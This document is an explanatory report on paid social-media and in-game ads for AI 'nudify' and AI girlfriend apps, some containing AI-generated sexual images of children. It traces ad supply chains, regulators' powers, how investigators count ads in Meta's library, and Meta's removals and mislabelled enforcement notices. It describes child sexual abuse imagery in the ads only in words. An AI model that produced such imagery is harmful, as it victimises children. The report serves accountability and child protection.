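# AI-Generated Sexual Content in Paid Advertising: The Danger to Children and How Regulators Police the Ads

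## The ads, the companies behind them and the ways they can harm a child

Some AI apps alter photographs to make people appear naked, and others simulate a girlfriend. Their developers buy ads on social networks, video sites and app stores and inside mobile games. Many of the ads are sexual, and some have contained AI-made sexual images of children. Unlike ordinary users' posts, these ads appear because a platform or an advertising company is paid to show them.

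On 22 April 2025 one such ad appeared inside a mobile game called Screw Away 3D. The AI-generated video showed a young female character sitting on a bed in a brightly coloured, pyjama-style outfit. She introduced herself as "your AI girlfriend" and offered to be "anything you need". The ad promoted Dialogue: AI Friend Chat Bot, a chatbot app from Pheon Inc. The UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), agreed with a complainant that the character seemed to be under 18 and that the ad portrayed her in a sexual way, although nothing in it was explicit. The ad ran even though two companies had rules against such content. Pheon said its policy required characters to be adults and ruled out implied sexual content, and Moloco, the company that served the ad, decided that it broke Moloco's rules on adult content.

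### Three kinds of ad

Pheon was selling an AI companion app, a chatbot that simulates a friend or romantic partner. The person in an ad for such an app can be entirely invented, as Pheon's character was.

A nudify app works on real people. It is an app or website that uses AI to make a sexual or nude image of a real person from an ordinary photo. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, map the technologies behind these images. They point out that the user needs no technical skill and that a yearbook picture or a social media post is enough to start from. The output is non-consensual intimate imagery, the general term for real or synthetic sexual images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. If the photo is of a child, the output is also child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, a term that takes in AI-made images wherever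 the law covers them. (The older phrase "child pornography" has fallen out of use because a child cannot consent.)

The most serious kind of ad itself contains an AI-made sexual image of a child. In September 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, documented such ads on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta. Its report, *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, describes a common format in which AI altered a photo of a child so that the child appeared to take part in a sexual act. Some of the photos showed real children and came from social media posts and websites.

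One ad can belong to two of these kinds, because "nudify" and "companion" describe the product while "containing CSAM" describes the picture. Most of the ads in the Tech Transparency Project's investigation promoted AI image or video apps, many of them able to nudify. A few led to apps for private internet connections, which don't make images. An app can also be both a companion app and a nudify app. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* describes a companion app whose users could upload a photo of anyone, choose a personality and pay for "hot photos" from the resulting chatbot. If those photos are sexual images of the person in the upload, the app is a nudify app regardless of how its developer labels it.

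The kinds of ad are still worth separating, as Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* does in its counts, because a rule written for one kind can miss another. A ban on nudify apps would not have covered Pheon's ad, and a rule against sexual portrayals of minors does not cover a nudify ad that shows only a grown woman.

An ad doesn't reliably show what an app can do. The developer of a video app called PixVideo told the ASA that its product could not remove clothing, though its YouTube ad clearly implied that it could. Apple described the opposite problem to the Tech Transparency Project, saying that developers had submitted apps that complied with Apple's rules and introduced nudify features later.

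### From the developer to the viewer's phone

The developer pays to advertise the app. On Facebook or Instagram, an advertiser normally bids for space in an online auction, and Meta keeps what the winner pays. China blocks both services, so developers there mostly go through a reseller, an agency that the platform has authorised to sell its ad space to other advertisers. The Reuters articles collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describe this arrangement, drawing on internal Meta documents. Meta pays its main Chinese resellers a commission of roughly 10% on the ads they bring in. The resellers recruit smaller agencies, which bring clients of their own, so Meta may have little idea whose ad it is running.

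Platforms review ads before and while they run. Meta's review can cover an ad's pictures, video, text and landing page. The Reuters articles describe a concession to the resellers, whose ads can stay up after automated systems flag them until a human has reviewed them, which may take days. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that the company blocks or removes large numbers of ads from its Chinese partners, usually before users see them, and cuts the commission of partners who place too many bad ones. The documents cover banned advertising in general, especially scams, so they are better evidence of how the reseller channel works than of how Meta treats sexual ads.

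The chain is shorter for ads inside mobile games. The advertiser pays an ad network, a company that places ads in other companies' apps and sites, and the game's publisher earns money by selling ad space to the network. For *Online ad supply pathway of in app ads that harmfully objectify women*, the ASA traced several sexualised ads along this route, including two for an AI chatbot app, and asked everyone involved what they had checked. The network moderated the ads, and the publishers told it which categories to block. Some ads carried a label such as "simulation", so a block on adult content did not catch them, and the ASA could not establish whether the advertiser or the network had chosen the label. One publisher said it had no direct control over the millions of ads that several networks served through its apps.

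A viewer who taps the ad usually lands in an app store. Apple told the ASA that its reviewers examine apps and updates but play no part in serving the ads inside them. Its guidelines require those ads to suit the app's age rating, but developers do not have to submit them for approval. If the viewer pays for a subscription or tokens in the app, both the developer and the store earn money. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* puts Apple and Google's commission at up to 30%. If the ad leads to a website instead, card companies and other payment processors handle the sale. The stores also sell advertising, and the Tech Transparency Project found Apple and Google running ads for nudify apps in their own search results.

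A platform is generally paid for showing the ad, whether or not anyone installs the app, while a store earns its commission only when a user pays.

An outsider can sometimes reconstruct the chain from the platform's ad library, its public, searchable archive of the ads it has run. EU law requires large platforms to disclose who benefited from an ad and who paid for it. The name may be the reseller's, however. The Tech Transparency Project traced thousands of ads to accounts that named GatherOne, one of Meta's Chinese resellers, as advertiser and payer, and it took the developers' details from the app stores. (GatherOne has since suspended new ad account applications for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services.)

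### Three ways to harm a child

An ad can harm a child by depicting the child, by reaching the child as a viewer, or by bringing a tool to someone who then uses it against the child. People who write about these ads often treat these harms as one, but each requires quite different proof.

An advertiser that turns a girl's photo into a sexual video wrongs her by depicting her this way, even before any stranger sees it, and every viewing makes the harm worse. The evidence is the ad, the original photo and proof of her age. The Tech Transparency Project matched several ads to photos of real children in this way.

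An invented character is a harder case because there is no particular child to protect. The objection to Pheon's ad was that it presented a childlike figure as sexually available. The ASA based its finding on her face, voice, build, mannerisms and clothes. Because she has no actual age, the ASA had little choice but to judge how viewers would see her.

Reach, the usual measure of an ad's delivery, is the number of accounts to which a platform showed the ad at least once. It does not reliably show how many children saw the ad, because a child may have given a false age when opening an account. For its study of games, the ASA set up test profiles, some registered as children, and recorded the ads they received. The child profiles received sexualised ads, so registering as a child did not reliably keep them out. The ASA warned against estimating real children's exposure from this. The warning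 is fair because the profiles opened a small set of games on a fixed routine. A game's age rating is also weak evidence that children see its ads, since a rating of 3 means that the game is suitable for a three-year-old, not that young children play it.

Even proof that children saw an ad would not show how it affected them. The ASA cites surveys in which women and girls describe the effect of sexist material online, but those surveys are almost entirely about content other than advertising.

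Harm done with the tool itself takes the most steps to link to an ad. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that predators were "weaponising" nudify apps to create illegal images of children, according to the BBC's *Meta urged to go further in crackdown on 'nudify' apps*. To connect such a case with advertising, an investigator needs the image, the app that produced it and some evidence that an ad led the user to the app. Ding and colleagues list search engines, app stores and online forums among the other ways people find these tools, so an investigator can't assume that an ad was involved.

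Proof of one harm is therefore not proof of another. The ASA's finding about Pheon's character does not show that any child was playing Screw Away 3D that day, or that anyone used the chatbot to harm a child. The Tech Transparency Project reports that the advertiser aimed one ad containing CSAM at adult men. That is some reason to doubt that children saw it, but the ad harms the girl in the picture whoever sees it. A nudify ad that shows only an adult, and reaches only adults, can still lead someone to make a sexual image of a schoolchild.

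### Who can order what

Advertising regulators judge ads against an advertising code, and they are often funded by the industry and unable to issue fines. The ASA applies the CAP Code, the UK code for non-broadcast advertising, and is funded by a levy on advertising spending. According to *How the system works*, a guide by CAP, the committee that writes the code, when the ASA upholds a complaint it tells the advertiser to change or withdraw the ad and publishes the ruling. CAP can also ask media companies to refuse the advertiser space. CAP calls bad publicity the principal sanction, but this can only deter advertisers that have a reputation to protect.

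A statutory regulator has only the powers that legislation gives it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can fine a broadcaster that persistently runs ads in breach of the broadcast code, or withdraw its licence, according to the ASA's account of sanctions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report. Neither power covers Pheon's ad, which appeared in a game and showed no real person. For non-broadcast ads, the ASA can refer an advertiser that refuses to comply to Trading Standards, the UK's local consumer-protection authorities. According to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*, Trading Standards decides independently whether to act. It can ask a court for an injunction, but the ASA and CAP describe this route mainly for misleading ads, and its use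 against an ad that is sexual but not misleading is less certain.

Prosecutors bring charges, and a criminal court decides whether to convict and what sentence to impose. They can seek far heavier penalties than any regulator can impose. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US Senator Mark Warner (2026) noted that distributing or advertising CSAM is a federal crime with mandatory minimum sentences of five to fifteen years. But prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, which normally includes proving what the accused knew.

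A civil court can order a defendant to stop, take material down or pay compensation, but only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. That may be the victim, as under a New York law that lets individuals ask a court to make a website permanently remove intimate images. It may also be a public official, as in Arkansas, where the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used for sexual deepfakes. San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu (2026), wrote to Meta about the ads containing CSAM in September 2026. Neither Chiu's letter nor Warner's compels Meta to do anything, though Chiu's office can go to court.

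### Why a paid ad is not just another post

A platform may not know that a user has posted an abusive image until somebody complains. But it agrees to carry each ad, has a chance to inspect it first and is paid to show it to people who did not ask for it. The Tech Transparency Project makes this argument against Meta, which approved the ads and collected the revenue. The distinction matters most in the United States, where a law called Section 230 shields platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

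Platforms also choose which ordinary posts to recommend and sell advertising beside them, so ads are not the only content for which they select an audience and profit from it. Approval of an ad may mean only that an automated system did not flag it. It proves that the platform had an opportunity to stop the ad, but not that anyone there knew what was in it. A game publisher is even further removed from the ad when a network fills its advertising space. CAP's guide gives the advertiser principal responsibility, but also places a duty on publishers and anyone else who helps to place the ad.

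However, a company can learn about an ad's content while the ad is still running. The Tech Transparency Project reported active ads containing CSAM to Meta, and in many cases Meta replied that the ad did not break its advertising standards. In those cases, Meta can hardly claim that it had not been told about the ad.

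## Finding and counting the ads

Most of the public evidence about nudify ads comes from outsiders who search Meta's ad library. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has produced the longest series of counts, from a few thousand ads over one summer to more than 25,000 over a year. Each total includes only the ads an investigator found by starting from particular names and using a particular definition of a nudify app, so it is usually a minimum. Two investigators who search the same platform in the same months can get very different numbers.

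### How an investigator builds a count

Investigators usually start by searching for the web addresses of nudify apps they already know and the pages that have advertised them. Meta's ad library lets anyone filter ads by country and search by keyword across Facebook and Instagram, according to a guide by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* reported in January 2025 that three web domains leading to one nudify app, CrushAI, had about 350 active ads and more than 5,000 in all. Searching for known addresses produces few false matches but finds only advertisers that are already known. Searching for general keywords also finds new advertisers, but it returns many harmless photo editors and can miss ads that avoid the obvious words.

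The investigator then opens the destination to see what it sells, which can greatly reduce the count. The Tech Transparency Project collected 30,800 ads for face-swap and other AI apps that named the reseller GatherOne. After testing the apps, it could confirm that about 7,600 of the ads, roughly a quarter, promoted apps able to nudify. Some of the remaining ads may have done so too. Some apps had left the stores before the group could test them, and it tried only free features, so it would have missed an undressing tool behind a paywall. Developers also disguise their apps. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026) describes 19 apps that Apple removed because they concealed such tools behind ordinary features.

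Indicator's recent audits use a looser test, counting ads for services that promise to undress people. Some services in its January 2026 audit apparently failed to deliver the promised nudes, and Indicator suspects that scammers had entered the market. Whether to include the scams depends on what the count is meant to measure. An ad that promises to undress someone breaks Meta's rules even if the product is a fraud, but it does not give anyone a working tool.

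The investigator also has to decide whether to count ads for apps that make sexualized images without nudity. The 7,600 ads that the Tech Transparency Project counted include some for apps that put a woman's face on a bikini-clad body. Indicator has written about a tool from an American digital-fashion company whose ads invited users to dress other people in sexually suggestive outfits.

Matching repeated pictures and accounts raises the count again. Indicator tracked CrushAI across dozens of domains and hundreds of advertiser accounts over about a year, so a search for any one of them would have found only a small part of the campaign. After Meta removed the ads for the three domains in 404 Media's article, about 230 of the same ads were still running for a fourth domain. Matching can wrongly link advertisers, though, because they copy each other. One nudify service in Indicator's January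 2026 audit seemed to be impersonating a larger one, even copying its logo. A shared video is a good reason to investigate an advertiser, but it does not prove who owns the account.

An advertiser can upload one video hundreds of times, and each upload can have its own entry in the library. Counting every entry shows how often the platform accepted something it bans. To show how many different videos the platform's systems needed to recognise, researchers would count each video once. Indicator counts ads, and the 4,215 it found from the summer of 2025 promoted 15 services, an average of 281 each. Researchers must still remove duplicates that the search itself creates, when the same ad turns up in a search for its web address and again in a search for its page name.

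Last, the investigator records what happened to each ad. GIJN's guide warns that an ad may run for only a day and that non-political ads can disappear from a library when the campaign ends, so a monthly search will miss some. The reporter Craig Silverman advises checking often, retesting keywords and taking screenshots. Screenshots are the wrong method for anything that may be CSAM, since possessing the image can be a crime. The ad's library number is enough for a report. Meta's library can show that the company removed an ad for breaking its standards, but the Tech Transparency Project could not tell whether Meta had removed the GatherOne ads during or after their scheduled run. An investigator who notes each ad's status at every check can at least narrow down when it was removed.

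### The CrushAI count

The first large count in the series covered one app, CrushAI. Alexios Mantzarlis, a Cornell Tech researcher who later co-founded Indicator, reported in a January 2025 newsletter that the app had run 8,010 ads on Facebook and Instagram. The newsletter is now in Indicator's archive.

Later accounts disagree about how long CrushAI took to run some 8,000 ads. According to the news site Quartz, Senator Dick Durbin told Meta that at least 8,010 ran in the first two weeks of January. CCStartup's *Meta sues nudify app Crush AI for violating advertising policies* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, says more than 8,000 ran between the fall of 2024 and January 2025. The first account implies about 570 ads a day and the second perhaps 60. 404 Media had seen CrushAI buying ads since early September, and most of the 5,000 ads it reported were no longer active. This fits the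 longer period slightly better but does not rule out a burst in January.

The whole campaign was probably larger than 8,010 ads. In June 2025 Indicator wrote that its reporting on CrushAI had led Meta to remove tens of thousands of ads, although that figure covers more than a year and may include ads for other services.

CrushAI relied heavily on ads. The three domains had about 240,000 visitors between them, and the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb estimated that 90% of the traffic came from Facebook or Instagram. But Indicator found that the most popular nudify services often get their users through referrals from adult websites, so the number of ads is a poor measure of the size of the whole trade.

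### The audits after June 2025

On 11 June 2025 Meta announced that it was suing CrushAI's maker and had developed technology to detect nudify ads. The same day, Indicator quickly found 13 active ads for a CrushAI website and more than 100 for other nudify services.

Indicator has since returned to the library several times. For the first of these audits, in September 2025, it worked with the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. They found that 4,215 ads for 15 services had run since the announcement, and that 163 were still running days before publication. While checking which ads Meta had taken down, Indicator found that the operator of one blocked website had already run 330 more ads through other pages and accounts.

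Later that month Indicator reported over 1,000 nudify ads and, separately, more than 2,000 for AI girlfriend services, most of them placed since June. Combining the two counts would have tripled the nudify figure, but two-thirds of the ads would have been for a different product.

The table lists the main counts by Mantzarlis and Indicator. Each daily average is the count divided by the number of days in the search period, assuming the search covered the whole period.

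| Period | What the count covers | Ads found | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks of January 2025 (disputed) | CrushAI only | 8,010 | about 570 |
| 11 June to September 2025 | 15 nudify services | 4,215 | about 45 |
| All of 2025 | Nudify ads on Meta | over 25,000 | about 70 |
| 4 December 2025 to 21 January 2026 | 13 websites and 6 apps | 4,431 | about 90 |
| February to early September 2026 | Websites promising to undress people in photos | 11,336 | about 50 |

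Adding up the column would count many ads twice, because the 2025 total includes the summer's ads and ads from December 2025 can also be in the January audit. The 2025 total and the last row cover separate periods and together come to more than 36,000 ads.

### What an 85.7% removal rate leaves out

Indicator's September 2026 audit is the most informative about enforcement. Meta eventually removed 9,720 of the 11,336 ads (85.7%) and took no action against the other 1,616.

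At least 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already written about and reported to Meta. Even if all 1,616 surviving ads were in this group, Meta ran at least 4,293 ads for previously reported advertisers before removing them. Meta told Indicator that the findings were another instance of criminals changing tactics to evade moderation, and that it would review the ads in the sample. Changing tactics is a more convincing explanation for the 5,427 ads whose advertisers Indicator had not reported before.

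A removal rate of 85.7% does not show how many people saw the ads before they were removed. Suppose two platforms each carry 100 nudify ads and remove 86 of them. The first removes them within minutes, when each ad has reached ten accounts. The second takes two weeks, by which time each has reached 5,000. Both can report a removal rate of 86%, but the removed ads reached up to 860 accounts on the first platform and up to 430,000 on the second. Removing an ad after its campaign has ended does not prevent anyone from seeing it. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, made a similar point to Indicator about revenue, which Meta has already earned from an ad it removes late.

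The 85.7% figure also doesn't measure the success rate of Meta's ad review. The archive contains only ads that ran, so all 11,336 had already passed the first check. Meta may have rejected far more at that stage, or hardly any. Some removals also resulted from the investigation itself, as Meta took down hundreds of ads after Indicator's inquiry in September 2025.

Reach would be a better measure of exposure than the number of ads, but Meta publishes it for only some regions. The 4,215 ads from the summer of 2025 reached 359,547 users in the EU and the UK, an average of about 85 per ad, although some of the ads may never have run there. Such a low average suggests that many of these ads reach almost nobody and a few account for most of the reach, in which case the number of ads is a weak guide to exposure. Indicator scaled the figure up by population and estimated a global reach of well over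 one million. The same calculation gives nearly five million if China is left out. It assumes that the advertisers bought ads as heavily everywhere else as they did in Europe, which nobody has shown. The European figure may also count some people more than once, if it adds together the reach of separate ads.

For the 2026 audit, Indicator says only that the ads reached millions of users.

### Whether the ads are increasing

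The daily average fell from about 90 ads in the January 2026 audit to about 50 in the September one. This drop does not by itself show that Meta's enforcement had started to work.

The series can't support that conclusion. The January audit covered 13 websites and 6 apps, while Indicator describes the later ads as promoting websites, so a shift of advertising towards apps could look like an overall fall. Some ads also vanish from the library, so a search that covers seven months may miss more of its early ads than one that covers seven weeks. A single advertiser can also change the count substantially. If CrushAI really ran 8,010 ads in two weeks, it accounted for almost a third of the 2025 total, and its disappearance would lower the next count regardless of what other advertisers did.

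A rise in the count would be just as ambiguous, because investigators get better at finding the ads. Each audit adds names to the list that the next one can start from.

Measuring a trend would require running the same searches in the same countries every week, applying one definition throughout, and reporting newly discovered services separately from the original list. It would also require measuring how many people the ads reached. The existing audits provide only minimum counts, but those are enough to show that Meta kept running thousands of nudify ads after it announced its new detection technology in June 2025.

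### TikTok and the question of what is an ad

There is much less evidence about TikTok. Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-made content, found more than 50 sexually suggestive TikTok ads for AI apps that let users make deepfakes. According to ThreatCluster's *TikTok Hosts Ads for AI Apps Enabling Nonconsensual Deepfakes*, the ads drew tens of thousands of views between December 2025 and February 2026. The news site Business Insider independently saw many of them and alerted TikTok, which removed them and said it had banned accounts that broke its rules.

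Copyleaks and Indicator searched different platforms by different methods, and nobody has run the same search on both. The counts of fifty ads on TikTok and thousands on Meta therefore don't show that TikTok has fewer of these ads.

A second Copyleaks report, in November 2026, identified nearly 50 apps able to make sexual deepfakes and described TikTok ads as their main form of promotion. This time TikTok said it could not find the ads, as Qué!'s *Deepfakes sexuales TikTok* (2026) reports. According to CaraComp's *TikTok's Response to Nearly 50 Deepfake Apps on Social Media* (2026), TikTok also said the examples looked like user posts and a profile page. CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, correctly replies that failing to find an ad does not prove it never ran, but this is not evidence that the ads did run. Apple had removed three of the apps in July, which is evidence about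 the apps but not about who paid to promote them.

The spring findings are stronger because a second organisation saw the ads and TikTok acted on them. The November examples should stay out of any count of paid ads until someone produces a library entry or a screenshot showing the label that marks a post as paid.

### Ads that the counts miss

Nearly all the large counts are of ads on Meta, partly because Meta's ad library is comparatively easy to search. When GIJN described Google's library, it had no keyword search and covered only advertisers that had chosen to verify their identity, which advertisers with something to hide are unlikely to do. Indicator has also found nudify ads on Google, but a smaller count there could reflect the library's limits rather than fewer ads. To find ads inside mobile games, the ASA had to set up test profiles and record whatever appeared.

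Disclosure also varies by country. The Tech Transparency Project's GatherOne search relied on the payer names that EU law requires. Investigators have much less information about an ad that runs only in a country without such a rule.

Even in the EU, the disclosed names can fail to identify the advertiser. In their September 2025 audit, Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found nudify advertisers listed under names such as "ddd" and "111", and concluded that Meta's system appeared to let advertisers easily enter fake or nonsense names. Counting advertisers by name is therefore unreliable, because one operator can use several names and unrelated operators can use the same one. The disclosures for ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so an investigator can sometimes identify the advertiser behind an EU ad by finding the same ad there.

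False payer names make the evidence biased as well as incomplete. The Tech Transparency Project could collect its GatherOne ads because the accounts had named a real company. The same kind of search misses an operator that enters gibberish, so a count based on payer names will overrepresent advertisers that filled in the form honestly.

Neither of the two largest investigations of 2026 appears to have come close to a full count of the nudify ads that Meta ran in the months that both covered. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project found its ads between April and June, well within the period of Indicator's audit. Yet Indicator could link only about 40 of its 11,336 ads to GatherOne, based on similar names. If the true overlap is anywhere near that small, the two investigations together found almost 19,000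 ads. They found different ads partly because one looked mainly at apps and the other at websites, though more of Indicator's ads may have come through GatherOne under other names.

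## Identifying children in the ads themselves

Most of the ads in those counts break the rules because of the product they sell. A smaller number contain a sexual image of a child in the ad itself. On 8 September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported 332 such ads on Facebook and Instagram, with children ranging from toddlers to young teenagers. Most of the ads showed a clip of adult pornography before the AI-altered photo of a child, and the ads had captions, voiceovers and background music in common.

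Of the 332 ads, 298 led to AI image or video apps in Apple's or Google's store, and 253 of those promoted apps from developers in China. The group tested the apps and confirmed that 182 of the ads led to App Store apps that could undress people or put them into sexual videos. Ten of the apps had the same design and templates, and many of the ads came from empty Facebook pages that often used the same profile picture. The number of people behind the ads may therefore be far smaller than the number of ads.

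The ads reached more than 29,000 accounts in the EU and about 6,800 in the UK. Some reports on the investigation, including The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), treat the EU figure as the total. An AI-written summary from the OECD, *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), calls it global. The figure can't be global, because Meta's ad library gives reach only for some regions, and the ads also ran in the United States, India and Australia. Two ads each reached more than 2,500 accounts in the EU, while others reached only a handful.

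### An earlier batch, and a different case in India

The OECD summary dates the ads to 2025 and 2026, whereas the Tech Transparency Project says they ran "this year". The wider dates probably come from an earlier batch of 53 ads, which the group gave to Wired for an article published on 5 August 2026. Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* says those ads ran between November 2025 and August 2026. The September report dates several of its examples to between February and August 2026, so 2026 is the better date for the 332 ads.

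The two batches shouldn't be added together because some ads may be in both. In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, San Francisco City Attorney Chiu (2026) describes the second batch as an expansion of the first. If the batches do overlap, a few of the 332 ads may have run in late 2025.

The August batch also seems to cover a wider range of pictures. Chiu describes it as containing AI-generated CSAM "or sexualized depictions of children". Warner notes that some of the ads used a child's picture only as the thumbnail for explicit material, while others put a child's face on an adult's body.

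The BBC's investigation in India, published in July 2026, found a different trade, in which 30 Instagram ads led to channels on the messaging app Telegram where sellers offered CSAM for little more than a dollar. In Democracy Now!'s *Exposing Instagram's Darkest Secret*, the BBC reporter Divya Arya says she set up a separate account on a new phone and followed the suggestive videos that Instagram recommended. Instagram began showing her ads for adult pornography, and then ads of children with adults in sexual situations. She confirmed that the material was for sale and reported the ads and channels to the Indian authorities.

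India's government ordered Meta to remove the ads and explain within seven days how they had passed review, according to Stan's *India orders Meta to pull Instagram child abuse ads* (2026). Meta replied in *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) that it had disabled several of the ads before anyone raised them and had since removed more. But the BBC found further ads days after Meta had told the broadcaster that all of them were gone, according to MediaPost's *Meta*.

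Arya does not describe the material as AI-made, so the 30 ads are evidence about Meta's ad review and should not be counted as AI-generated CSAM. The distinction also affects what police need to do, because a recording of real abuse can lead them to a child who is still in danger, whereas a doctored photo from a sports club may show a girl nobody has physically abused.

### Matching photos and judging age

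Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) lists three sources of the real children's photos that the Tech Transparency Project matched to ads: a press photo of a young member of a European royal family, the Instagram account of a 14-year-old girl, and a series of stock photos. Matching is easier because the ads usually show the child's photo before AI animates it. An investigator who finds the same photo on an older page that identifies the child does not have to guess her age.

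Failure to find a match proves little, because the photo may have come from a private account, or AI may have generated the child as well as the video. The group says only that "multiple" photos showed real children, so the proportion of the 332 is unknown. One ad's voiceover claimed that all its characters were real people, but this is weak evidence because it was a sales pitch.

Without a match, the investigator has to go by appearance. The group described one girl who seemed not to have all her adult teeth yet and another in a school uniform. The teeth are better evidence, since an adult can wear a uniform. The body is a poor guide when AI may have put a child's face on an adult's body. If the whole person is synthetic, the investigator can judge only how old she looks, as the ASA did with Pheon's character.

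Mistakes are most likely with older teenagers. A 17-year-old girl can easily pass for an adult, so an investigator would probably count a nudify ad made from her photo as an ad showing a woman. The oldest children in the Tech Transparency Project's examples are young teenagers, which makes it less likely that the 332 include many adults and more likely that the group missed some children.

Others have checked at least part of the count. Chiu's office independently reviewed many of the ads, and he calls them "apparent" CSAM, which is appropriate because no court has ruled yet. Meta eventually classified more than a hundred as child exploitation, but that classification doesn't establish whether the children were real or the ads illegal. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) explained that its policy covers "real or non-real children" and extends to art and written descriptions.

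### Reporting an ad without keeping it

Because possessing CSAM can be a crime, researchers can't keep an archive of the ads for others to check. When Warner asked Meta for a list of the ads, he told the company to send ID numbers and leave out the content. An outside investigator can similarly record each ad's library number, dates, countries, reach, page name, payer and destination, with a brief written description. The best time to do this is just before reporting the ad, because its removal can erase evidence. Meta removed two of the ads before the Tech Transparency Project could learn where they led.

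The group reported every ad to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation. NCMEC passes information to the police and shares hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, so technology companies can block copies.

The group also reported 129 ads to Meta while they were still running. Meta took at least a week to review the reports. It replied that 73 of the ads did not break its advertising standards and that it had already removed the other 56, although six of those were still visible in the library. It removed one ad and cleared an identical copy. Another ad, made from a photo of a real preteen girl, had reached four accounts in the EU when the group reported it on 14 August. It reached 330 more before Meta took it down.

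Meta offers no way to report an ad that has stopped running, though anyone can still open it in the library. Chiu has asked the company to add one.

### The relabelled removals

By 1 September Meta had removed 183 of the 332 ads. The Tech Transparency Project sent Meta its findings the next day, and the company removed the other 149 within hours. It also changed the notices on 113 earlier removals to cite child exploitation. Meta had originally attributed those removals to its rules on adult nudity or adult sexual exploitation, or had said only that it had disabled the account.

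| Ad's record on 1 September | Ads | What Meta did after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, notice later left unchanged | 70 | Nothing further |
| Removed, notice did not mention children | 113 | Relabelled as child exploitation |
| Still visible in the library | 149 | Removed |

The notices on 1 September showed at most 70 removals for child exploitation, about a fifth of the ads. Even among the ads Meta had already removed, 62% had a wrong or uninformative label.

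In the following days the group found dozens more ads, including the one made from the royal child's photo. The total of 332 probably doesn't include them, since the ads in the table already add up to that number.

How much the wrong labels distort Meta's official counts is less clear. Meta says it removed 36 million pieces of content for child exploitation in 2025, a total that 113 ads would barely change, but it does not say how many of those pieces were ads. If Meta counted ads by the label on the public notice, it would miss many that contained CSAM. The error would be smaller if its internal records are more accurate than the notices, which they may be.

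Meta also says it removed 13 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2025 and found over 96% of them before anyone reported them. This rate leaves out anything Meta failed to find, so the 149 ads still visible on 1 September would not have lowered it until Meta removed them.

A wrong label could also mean that Meta did not report the ad to NCMEC, as US law requires once a platform knows of apparent CSAM. Chiu points out that the Tech Transparency Project's reports do not show whether Meta made any such reports. Meta did not answer when the group asked whether it had informed law enforcement. Meta's overall reporting figures don't show this either. Its apps sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, but Meta acknowledges that it groups some viral images into a single report and that it sent a wave of duplicate reports in mid-2025.

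In a letter of 18 November, senators including Ron Wyden and Ben Ray Luján have asked Meta how the 332 ads passed review and how many it had already identified (U.S. Senate, 2026). They want answers by 9 December.

### Meta's reply and the harm to the child

Meta did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project's request for comment. But Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the company does not tolerate child exploitation, "whether real or AI-generated", and had already removed many of the ads. He said that most had fewer than 200 impressions and that the advertisers had spent less than $5,000 in all, which works out to at most about $15 an ad.

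Stone also blamed changing tactics, as Meta did in its reply to Indicator. That is a weak explanation for identical copies with the same captions. Engadget reported that the group's director, Katie Paul, had told Wired that the advertisers in the August batch made no effort to disguise the images.

Meta told Wired in August that many of those ads predated new AI technology for blocking violations at upload. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a press release from the organisation that runs the Tech Transparency Project, says hundreds of new ads ran after that statement. Fewer than 332 must have run after it, because some of the 332 ads ran between February and April. But the ads from mid-August and September show that the technology missed some violations.

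Meta's best point is that the audience was small, and the reach figures broadly support it. The ads reached an average of about 108 accounts each across the EU and the UK, which limits how many people they could have upset or tempted. But by the time the ad made from the preteen's photo had reached four accounts, the advertiser had already sexualized her to sell an app. The advertiser could also upload the same file again from another page. Impressions measure how often Meta delivered an ad, so they would not include people who opened it later in the library.

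An ad can wrong the girl pictured in it even if she never learns of it, just as a man who secretly films a woman in a changing room wrongs her even if she never finds out and he never shows the film to anyone. The girl may then suffer no distress, and it probably makes a great difference to her whether her classmates see the ad. Ars Technica reports that the US Justice Department regards AI-made CSAM as just as harmful as other CSAM, though this is a legal authority's position rather than a measurement of what happens to the children in the pictures.

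To estimate how many children these ads harmed by depicting them, investigators would need to know how many of the 332 used real photos and how many different children those photos showed.

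## Establishing whether children see the ads

An ad can also harm a child who only sees it. Counts of nudify ads don't show how often children see them, and figures on reach by age are little help when children give false ages.

Direct evidence that children see these ads is scarce. In spring 2024 the ASA used test profiles to monitor ads in mobile games and recorded two for an AI chatbot app, both served to a profile set up as a girl. Most other studies of children's exposure counted ads for alcohol, gambling and junk food, so they are more useful for showing how ads get past age limits than for estimating how many children see ads for AI apps.

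### The ages in an ad library

Meta's ad library breaks down reach by age for ads shown in the EU. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* gives an overall total, and an investigator can go further by adding up the accounts reached that are registered to under-18s. This is the cheapest method because it needs no test accounts or volunteers.

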